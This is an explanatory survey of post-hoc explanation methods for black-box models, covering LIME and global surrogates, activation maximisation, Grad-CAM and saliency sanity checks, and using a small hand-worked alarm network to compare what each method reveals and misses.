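# Combining proxy-model, activation-based and perturbation-based explanations of black-box models

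## What is a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model?

A post-hoc explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of the model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for producing such explanations. It usually studies black-box models, whose users cannot follow how the input leads to the output, either because the owner hides the process or because it is too complex. Most methods fit a simpler model that imitates the original, read the numbers that units inside a neural network produce, or change something, such as the input, and record what happens to the output. These approaches give different kinds of explanation, and researchers have proposed several ways to combine them.

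### Secret models and complex models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. COMPAS, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it combines its more than 130 factors. The task does not seem to require a black box, since Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well.

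Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity, mainly their size. Nobody can hold millions of parameters in mind while retracing a calculation. Even a decision tree, normally a readable type of model, can become a black box if it has thousands of branches. Someone could download all the weights of a network (the numbers set by training) and still have no idea how it works. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, makes this point to argue that "transparent" and "understandable" are not synonyms. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, add that weights and activations are adjustable numbers with no content of their own. This claim is more open to dispute, and much of the work on activations is done in the hope that some of them do stand for something.

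A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complex to follow, and publishing it removes only the secrecy. Secrecy also limits which explanation methods a person can use. A bank's customer can at most submit altered applications to its credit model and compare the answers, while the bank's engineers can read every number in the model and may still be unable to follow it. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) treats opacity as relative to a person, so a system is opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for their purposes.

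### What an explanation has to do

Those purposes vary. In Speith's example, someone whose loan application fails should be able to find out whether the decision rested on valid criteria or on a stand-in for skin colour. An engineer may want to find a fault. Both need an explanation of the model, not the world, so if a credit model relies on bad reasons, a good explanation will include them.

A complete description of the model would be perfectly accurate but too large to be useful. Schuster and Boge borrow Anders Søgaard's formulation of this problem, which is to choose the explanation that minimises a weighted sum of its discrepancy from the model and its size. The right weighting depends on the reader. A developer who is debugging will accept a long explanation for the sake of detail, but a user deciding whether to trust one prediction generally will not.

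Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the refusal of one loan, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. A very large decision tree can be easy to explain locally but hard to explain globally, because readers can trace a single case down its branches even if they cannot grasp the whole tree.

Even a global explanation may leave out most of what happens inside a model. Kästner and Crook give the example of a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output varies with one input feature. The plot covers the whole model but doesn't show how the model's parts produce the curve. They also describe a failure of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label correctly identifies the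 decisive part of the picture, but it doesn't explain why the written word affects the classification more than the fruit does. Researchers learned more by looking inside CLIP, where they found neurons that respond both to images and to text.

Many local explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. Rudin shows two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. So an attribution can show where the relevant information is without showing how the model uses it.

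### Fidelity, faithfulness and access

Fidelity is the degree to which the outputs of a simpler, imitating model match those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. For yes/no outputs it can be the share of inputs on which they agree. For numerical outputs, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses the statistic R²:

fidelity = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is the black box, g is the imitation, E is the average over the chosen inputs and Var is the variance. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that g does no better than always guessing f's average output.

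Fidelity, or how well a proxy model imitates the black box, depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and measured how well a linear model imitated it. Fidelity was about 0.65 within that range and 0.29 among the lowest-income tenth of homes. A fidelity figure is therefore of very little use unless the inputs are also reported.

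An imitation can match a model closely and still predict real outcomes less accurately than the model does. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear imitation matched a network with a fidelity of 0.92. Its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

Faithfulness is a different property from fidelity. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model uses to reach its output. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, without using race as an input. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that relies on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions. Its fidelity would be high, but the explanation "this person is high-risk because of their race" would be false of the model. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica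 made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race.

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) merged the vocabulary of more than 50 surveys. They found that some authors use "fidelity" mainly for models that imitate another model and "faithfulness" more generally, while others, including Schwalbe and Finzel, treat the words as synonyms. Rudin's example is a good reason to distinguish the terms. Another is that anyone who can query both models can calculate fidelity, whereas faithfulness is hard to check because researchers typically have no independent record of the correct explanation to compare a method's explanation with. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem.

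A method is model-agnostic if it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can be applied to any model. Model-specific methods need access to the model's internal workings or require a particular architecture. Schwalbe and Finzel add a hybrid class for methods that need some intermediate outputs but not the full design. CNIL's *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, a guide from the French data-protection authority, also divides local methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Schuster and Boge warn that an explanation derived only from outputs may reflect correlations in the data or quirks of the method. It is a separate question whether methods that rely on sampled inputs or a fitted imitation of the model are fully model-agnostic.

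### Three families of method

Proxy-model methods run the black box on many inputs, collect the outputs and fit a readable model to the pairs. The readable model, also called a surrogate, may be a short decision tree or a weighted sum of features. TREPAN, a method from the 1990s, extracts a decision tree that is meant to hold for all inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method from 2016, fits a linear model around a single case. Both need only queries, so in principle an outsider can apply them to a secret model.

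Activation-based methods require access to a neural network's internals because they read or visualise its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. One common technique is activation maximisation, which *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) describes as a search for inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron or layer, to reveal the pattern it has learned to recognise. Another, Network Dissection, compares the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled as, say, a texture or an object. The most ambitious use of this access is mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska (2025) describes as a set of reverse-engineering techniques for uncovering the algorithms that neural networks compute.

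Perturbation-based methods change a model's input or internals and record how the output changes. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the input-based version, which removes, alters or masks one or more features and compares the new output with the original. RISE, for instance, dims random patches of an image and builds a heatmap of the patches that matter most to the model's confidence in a class. Perturbing the input requires only queries to the model, though often a great many. A researcher can also switch off part of the network, which is called ablation and requires access to the model's internals.

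### Other ways of sorting the methods

This is one of several classifications, and its categories overlap. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) also has three categories: perturbation-based, activation-based and backpropagation-based methods. Backpropagation-based methods pass signals backwards through the network to work out how the output depends on each input. Proxy models have no separate category. *Ada-SISE* (2021), which deals with image classifiers, divides methods into those based on backpropagation, perturbation and class activation maps, and notes that most of the last group also use backpropagation or perturbation. Backpropagation methods don't fit neatly into the scheme of proxies, activations and perturbations, because they need access to the inside of the network, like activation-based methods, but describe how small changes to the input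 would affect the output.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, list several criteria for sorting explanation methods, including access to the model and the technique by which a method searches for its answer. They classify LIME as perturbation-based. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classifies it under local surrogate models and adds that it builds the surrogate using perturbations. Both classifications are right, because LIME alters the input many times and then fits a proxy model to the results.

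Speith found this kind of disagreement throughout the field. Eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 classified methods in four ways: by how a method works, by what it produces, by independent dimensions such as local or global, and by a mixture of these. LIME appears in one paper as a surrogate model, in another as "explanation by simplification" and in a third as a perturbation-based measure of feature importance. Of two other attribution methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, one taxonomy counts only the first as perturbation-based and another counts only the second.

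Part of the cause is that the labels classify methods by different criteria. "Proxy model" describes what a method produces, "perturbation" what it does, and "activation" where it gets its information, so a single method can easily fit more than one label. Speith proposes recording how a method works and what it produces as separate dimensions, and letting a method carry several labels. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, goes further and describes each method as a sequence of steps with defined roles, such as interpreting the data, interpreting the model and aggregating the results. This record shows where each piece of evidence came from, but Zhong states that it does not establish that the explanation is faithful.

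### A small alarm network

With large networks the ground-truth problem makes it hard to tell which method has given the right answer. A network small enough to work through by hand avoids this. The one here controls an alarm and takes three yes/no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Inputs a and b are two sensors, and c is a button. Between the inputs and the output are three hidden units:

h1 = max(0, a + b − 1)

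h2 = c

h3 = max(0, a + c − 1)

The output is min(1, h1 + h2), where 1 means that the alarm sounds. Unit h1 is active only when both sensors trip, and h2 copies the button. Unit h3 is active when sensor a trips and someone presses the button, but it does not appear in the formula for the output, so it has no effect. In words, the alarm sounds if both sensors trip or someone presses the button. These are all the possible inputs:

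| a | b | c | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A method that can only query the alarm can use the columns for a, b, c and the output. A method with access to the inside can also use the three middle columns. The case to explain is the bottom row, a = b = c = 1, where both sensors have tripped, someone has pressed the button, and the alarm is sounding.

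## What does a proxy model explain, and what does it miss?

A reader can learn different things from a proxy model depending on its form and how much of the black box it imitates. It may imitate the black box only near a single case, as in LIME, or over the whole range of inputs.

### How LIME explains one output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME on the assumption that a model too complicated to imitate everywhere may still behave simply near one case. The method has five steps:

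1. Rewrite the case in terms that a person can read. A text becomes a list of words, each present or absent. An image becomes a set of patches of similar pixels, each either visible or greyed out. The black box itself may use quite different features.
2. Make altered copies of the case by switching off randomly chosen words or patches.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output, usually the probability of the class that needs explaining.
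4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the copies and their outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one objective:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, f is the black box and g is a candidate proxy from the family G, which in practice is the family of linear models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The chosen proxy, ξ(x), is the explanation. The mismatch is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

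L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy in the form the black box accepts, and z′ is the same copy written as a row of 1s and 0s marking each feature as present or absent. The closeness weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The penalty Ω is zero for a proxy with at most K features and infinite for a larger one, so K is a strict limit. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits the final weights by least squares.

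Querying the black-box model takes most of the time. With 5,000 altered copies of the input, explaining one output of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model really uses by applying it to models they could read directly. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews, using at most ten words from any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence because the words the models used were known, but the models were simple enough not to need LIME. The test also didn't check whether LIME gave the words the right weights.

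LIME can help people notice faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

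Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can express. And if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will imitate it well, though the user can measure how well the proxy fits the altered copies.

### Imitating the whole model

*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) lists the usual choices for a global proxy as linear models, decision trees, if-then rules and generalised additive models. Generalised additive models give each feature a curve instead of a single weight.

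Training a global proxy is much like training any other model, except that the proxy learns from the black box's predictions instead of the true answers. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) notes that this can raise fidelity substantially, which makes sense because a good proxy should copy the black box's mistakes too.

The black box can also label inputs that were not in the original data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses this to grow better decision trees. Each split divides the examples, so the lower branches of an ordinary tree may be fitted to very few of them. The extraction method samples new inputs as the tree grows and has the black box label them. Its trees had higher fidelity than two standard kinds of tree at every size compared, and its trees of size 31 also did substantially better than rule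 lists and decision sets.

A proxy model can have high average fidelity and still imitate the black box poorly for some groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured this for two kinds of global proxy, additive models and small decision trees. The fidelity gap between groups ranged from 0 to 13.5%, and gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers from each group. People in the group with lower fidelity are more likely to receive an explanation that doesn't fit the decision they got.

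High fidelity doesn't guarantee that a proxy model is faithful to the black box. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes the model-agnostic way to check faithfulness, which is to compare how the proxy and the black box rank features by importance. This test is unreliable if the method that produces the rankings is unreliable.

SP-LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, is a compromise between local and global explanation. It runs LIME on many cases, then selects a few whose explanations together cover the most important features. The reader gets a varied sample of the model's behaviour, but no guarantee about the cases in between.

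### The alarm explained by proxy

The alarm network has only eight possible inputs, so a proxy can cover all of them. Fitting a linear model by least squares, with every input counting equally, gives:

g = 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.75c

The intercept is 0. Each weight is the average output with that variable on minus the average output with it off. The alarm always sounds when someone presses the button, c, and it sounds for one in four of the other inputs, so c gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The alarm sounds for three of the four inputs with sensor a on and two of the four with it off, so a gets 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Sensor b gets the same weight by symmetry.

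| a | b | c | Alarm | Linear proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

The proxy's R² is 11/15, or about 0.73. It correctly shows that the button matters most and that both sensors matter equally. But for the case to explain, with all three inputs on, it predicts 1.25, which is more than the alarm can output. This happens because the proxy adds the effects of the sensors and the button, although the two sensors together or the button alone would be enough to sound the alarm. It also predicts a quarter of an alarm for a single tripped sensor, which does nothing alone. The three weights don't show that a and b work only together.

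A different measure of fidelity would not reveal the problem. If any proxy score above 0.4 counts as "alarm", the linear model agrees with the network on all eight inputs, so its fidelity is 100% even though its weights are just as misleading as before.

Adding products of the inputs removes the error and gives the exact rule:

ab + c − abc

The term ab is 1 when both sensors trip, and c is 1 when someone presses the button. Subtracting abc prevents double counting when both sensors trip and someone also presses the button. A reader could easily mistake the negative term for evidence against the alarm, so even an exact formula needs careful reading. The formula also gets long quickly, since including every possible product takes eight terms for three yes/no inputs and more than a million for 20.

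A decision tree can also reproduce the alarm exactly. One such tree checks the button first, predicts an alarm if it is on, and otherwise checks the two sensors. In the case being explained, this tree checks only the button. Another exact tree checks a and then b, and checks the button only if either sensor is off, so in the same case it checks only the sensors. Both trees have perfect fidelity on every possible input, but they yield different explanations for the same alarm.

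None of these proxies can show anything about the hidden units. A network without the idle unit h3 would give exactly the same proxies.

### How LIME can lose an important feature

The alarm's linear proxy fails because the network isn't linear. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME can also go wrong when the black box is linear. The paper analyses the version of LIME for tables of numbers, which divides each feature's range into boxes, usually four, that each hold an equal share of the data. For each feature, the proxy's only input is whether the sampled value falls in the same box as the value being explained.

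Suppose that the black box is a weighted sum of its features and that feature j has slope s_j, meaning that the output changes by s_j when the feature rises by 1. With enough samples, LIME's coefficient for feature j approaches a fixed value, which amounts to:

β_j = s_j × (average of feature j inside the box − average outside it)

Both averages weight the sampled points by their closeness to the case. The coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope, or gradient. A feature the model ignores has a slope of 0, so its coefficient is near 0. Repeated runs give similar answers if each uses enough samples.

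However, the multiplier in brackets differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a model with ten features whose output was 10x₁ − 10x₂, so two features mattered equally and the other eight had no effect. LIME gave the two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the bandwidth, which sets the width of the neighbourhood, from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient became zero.

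This happens because the bandwidth shifts the weighted cloud of samples relative to the box. At some settings, the box sits exactly in the middle of the cloud. The high values outside the box then cancel out the low ones, so the averages inside and outside are equal. The feature disappears from the explanation, although the model depends on it as much as before.

Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that the proxy's prediction for the case being explained is generally wrong, however many samples LIME takes. Their proof assumes a linear black box, normally distributed samples and no limit on the number of features in the proxy. They expect LIME to do worse on more complicated models, and they advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient. Their result is also a good reason to repeat the explanation with several bandwidths before treating a zero coefficient as proof that a feature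 is irrelevant.

### Proxies that bend

One way to improve a local proxy is to make it nonlinear. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) does this with HF-LIME, which replaces LIME's linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS joins straight segments at chosen points, using hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is flat up to the point t and rises after it. HF-LIME also draws its samples from a ball around the case being explained, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant points less weight.

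Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps the linear proxy. They used five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood widths, and measured each proxy's error on 50,000 points near the case. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement seems to come from the sampling rather than the curved proxy. In a few settings, HF-LIME's error was higher than LEMON's. With a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, at LIME's default width, it was 0.287 against LEMON's 0.228.

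Shrestha and colleagues tested only fidelity, not whether people can understand the explanations or whether the proxy relies on the same features as the black box. HF-LIME scores each feature by adding up the coefficients of all the hinge functions that involve it. The reader therefore still gets one number per feature and doesn't see the bends that made the proxy more accurate.

Bends would not help with the alarm either, because its inputs are only 0 or 1 and a straight line can pass through any two points. The proxy needs products of features, which MARS can include if the user allows them.

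### A cheap language model as a proxy

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues use "proxy" in a second sense, to mean a small language model that stands in for an expensive one. The small model is no easier to interpret than the original, and its only advantage is that queries cost less. One LIME explanation typically takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. Liu and colleagues instead run LIME, or a related attribution method called Kernel SHAP, on the small model and use the result to explain the large one. LIME still fits a linear model, so the final explanation approximates the small model, which itself only approximates the large one.

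This works only if the two language models behave alike near the case, which Liu and colleagues check in two stages. Before using a small model on a task, they compare its explanations with the large model's on up to 50 examples. They use the small model only if a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the large model's. Then, for each new input, they check that both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they use the large model to produce the explanation.

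The tests covered 12 language models on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short-answer questions, with three more datasets as a further check. In the first stage, 98.9% of approvals were correct. For GPT-4o, the proxy explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of the originals and saved 90.5% of the cost on average. The best small model available through a paid service cut costs by a factor of 10 to 15 on sentiment analysis and short-answer questions, but only by a factor of about five on multiple-choice questions.

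The 90% figure compares the proxy's explanation with one that is itself imperfect. On a dataset of film reviews, LIME applied to GPT-4o predicted GPT-4o's outputs on altered inputs 78.4% of the time. LIME applied to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, predicted GPT-4o's outputs 70.9% of the time. This is 90% of GPT-4o's own rate, and it leaves more than a quarter of the altered inputs wrongly predicted.

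The explanations could nevertheless identify bad examples in prompts cheaply. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed the examples that the explanations marked as harmful. On sentiment analysis, accuracy rose to 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random deletion. The screening compares only outputs, so it doesn't show that the small model reasons like the large one. Liu and colleagues expect the match to weaken on tasks that need difficult reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. All 12 models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

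### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues that a proxy does not explain the black box it imitates. A proxy that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and any other proxy is wrong for some inputs. If a proxy agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong. Rudin concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

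This argument works better against global proxies than local ones. A local proxy could match the black box perfectly around one case and still be useless as a replacement for it. It is also easy to check whether the two agree on that case, and to discard the explanation if they don't. But Rudin's main complaint is that a proxy may reach the right output using the wrong features, and checking agreement doesn't rule this out. The alarm's two decision trees agree with the network on every input and still give different reasons. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would be accurate for the alarm's linear proxy because its weights are differences between average outputs.

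Rudin instead proposes using a model that people can read. One three-rule model predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS, the algorithm that found it, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. LIME's objective has the same form, but it measures errors against the black box's predictions instead of actual outcomes. The CORELS rules are faithful because they make the predictions themselves.

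The dispute is mainly about how often such models exist. Rudin argues that a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. Rudin has some evidence for this conjecture. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but readable models performed just as well. On data about electrical faults in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%.

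These examples use tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Rudin also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. Nobody has a readable model that can replace a large language model, so the choice there is between an imperfect explanation and none. Rudin's case is strong for bail or credit decisions, where it seems reasonable to expect anyone who wants to use a black box to show first that a readable model would do worse.

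### Can an inaccurate explanation still be a good one?

One reply to Rudin, from the philosophy of science, is that scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, yet it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. On this view, LIME's linear model is an idealisation of the black box that leaves out detail on purpose so that people can see which features made the difference.

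The alarm example suggests that this is sometimes right. The linear proxy is a good idealisation for finding out which input matters most overall, but a bad one for explaining how the sensors set off the alarm, because they do so through the interaction that the proxy leaves out. The ideal gas law can ignore attraction between molecules because it makes little difference under ordinary conditions. Whether a proxy's omissions are equally harmless depends on the question.

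Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails, but someone looking at a single LIME explanation can't tell whether a coefficient of zero means that the feature is irrelevant or that the bandwidth was poorly chosen. They could find out by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes, since a black box is much easier to experiment on than most things scientists study. A proxy that passes tests like this deserves some trust. A proxy that attributes predictions to race when the model doesn't use race would fail, because it adds a cause that isn't there, which the need for simplicity can't justify.

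*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations, though approximations, can still produce scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test the ideas they suggest. The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues. Their best model for detecting type 2 diabetes focused on nerve structures and on alpha and delta cells, rather than on the beta cells that researchers usually emphasise. The explanations also led them to measure the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, which was significantly smaller in people with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

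This is a good example of an explanation leading to a discovery, but weak evidence for proxy models, because Klein and colleagues used attention and attribution methods, and the statistical analysis tested a claim about tissue, not about the model. An unfaithful explanation could have suggested the same measurement. A defendant or a loan applicant usually cannot run a follow-up study, so they need the explanation itself to be right.

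Oh also argues that readable models are no different in principle, because they too simplify the world. That is true, but when a readable model makes the decision, the only gap is between its predictions and what actually happens. Using a proxy to explain a black box adds a second gap, between the proxy and the black box, so people have two models to check.

Oh acknowledges that the argument rests on one case study and provides no way to measure whether an approximation is good enough. It also applies only if researchers have access to the model, which excludes proprietary systems such as COMPAS.

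## What do a network's activations explain, and what do they miss?

Activation-based methods let researchers look directly at what happens between a network's input and its output, which a proxy model does not show. For the alarm, they need to read only three activations, h1, h2 and h3. All three equal 1 in the case being explained, where both sensors have tripped and someone has pressed the button.

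Comparing this case with the other seven shows that h1 represents the two sensors together and h2 represents the button. These units feed the output separately, so two routes lead to the alarm, and both are active here. The linear proxy's three weights did not show this.

But h3 also equals 1. Someone who had only the activations might well report a nonexistent third route, from sensor a and the button together. An active unit doesn't necessarily affect the output. In the alarm, the formula for the output shows which units do, but in a large network researchers have to test this, for instance by ablation.

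Large networks also have too many units to compare by hand, and nobody has documented what each one does. Four techniques address these problems. Activation maximisation searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly, and class activation maps show which part of an image supports a given answer. Probes test whether a layer holds a particular piece of information. Sparse autoencoders re-express a layer's activations as features that may be easier to interpret.

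### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation solves this optimisation problem for a chosen unit:

x* = the x that maximises h(x) − λR(x)

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for input x, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural inputs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For an image classifier, the search usually starts from random noise. The computer calculates how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase the activation, and repeats this many times. The network's weights stay fixed. The final picture, often called a feature visualisation, might show fur, wheels or a curve.

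For h1, the search finds a = b = 1 with c either on or off, which describes the unit correctly. This works because the alarm accepts only 0 and 1. If the search could use any number, it could increase h1 = a + b − 1 without limit by choosing ever larger sensor readings. Image searches have a similar problem, since the input that activates a unit most strongly may look like nothing in the training data. The penalty R keeps the picture recognisable, but it also makes the picture partly reflect the researcher's idea of what an image should look like. The search also produces as clear a result for h3, which is idle, as for h1.

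In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two photographs would excite a group of units more. People who had first seen synthetic pictures, generated to strongly excite those units, were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Those who had instead seen ordinary photographs that strongly excited the units were right 92% of the time.

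Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled real photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process synthetic visualisations very differently from natural images. A picture that excites a unit may therefore be a poor guide to what the unit does with normal inputs.

More recently, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to describe what individual units in language models respond to and then write new text to excite them. Some of this text activated the units more strongly than anything in a corpus of ordinary text containing 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what strongly activates the units, but weaker evidence about moderate activations, which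 are much more common.

### Class activation maps

A class activation map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that support a particular answer, such as "dog". The best-known version, Grad-CAM, works on convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern at every position in an image. The activations for one pattern form a grid, or feature map, that shows where the pattern occurs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the method in two steps:

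α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S/∂A^k_ij

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

A^k is the k-th feature map in the last convolutional layer, i and j mark a position on it, and S is the network's score for the class. The derivative ∂S/∂A^k_ij measures how fast the score changes as the activation at that position rises. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over all Z positions to give each feature map a weight, α_k. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, leaving only the evidence in favour of the class.

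The alarm has no image, but each hidden unit can be treated as a feature map with one position. Grad-CAM uses the class score before the network turns it into a probability, and the nearest equivalent in the alarm is h1 + h2, before the cap at 1. The derivatives of this sum give weights of 1 for h1, 1 for h2 and 0 for h3. Multiplying the weights by the activations gives 1, 1 and 0, so combining activations with derivatives correctly identifies h3 as idle.

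Grad-CAM's map depends heavily on the choice of score. In the case being explained, h1 + h2 equals 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either unit has no effect on the final output. Grad-CAM applied to that output would give all three units a weight of 0 and produce a blank map, even though the alarm was sounding. This problem, called saturation, affects gradient methods generally.

Grad-CAM also adds the contributions together. For the alarm, the map would contain only the number 2, without showing that it came from two routes. For a photograph, the map shows where the evidence is but not which patterns the network found there, as with CLIP and the labelled apple.

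### The 2018 sanity checks

A heatmap that convincingly outlines a dog might do so whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. For Inception v3, an image classifier, they did this in 17 stages and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the originals. If a heatmap depends on what the network learned, it should change as more of the weights become random.

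Plain gradients, which show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, changed when the weights were randomized, and so did Grad-CAM's maps. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. It resembles the gradient method but discards negative values as it passes signals back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed in the same way.

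In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small images of digits and clothes and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave clearly different maps for networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, even for a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

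Some results depended on how the researchers measured change. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Yet the ranking of the scores, with their signs kept, lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately. Grad-CAM passed, but on one measure of visual similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

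An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps. This is strong evidence against judging an explanation by how it looks. But passing the tests proves much less than failing them, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass both.

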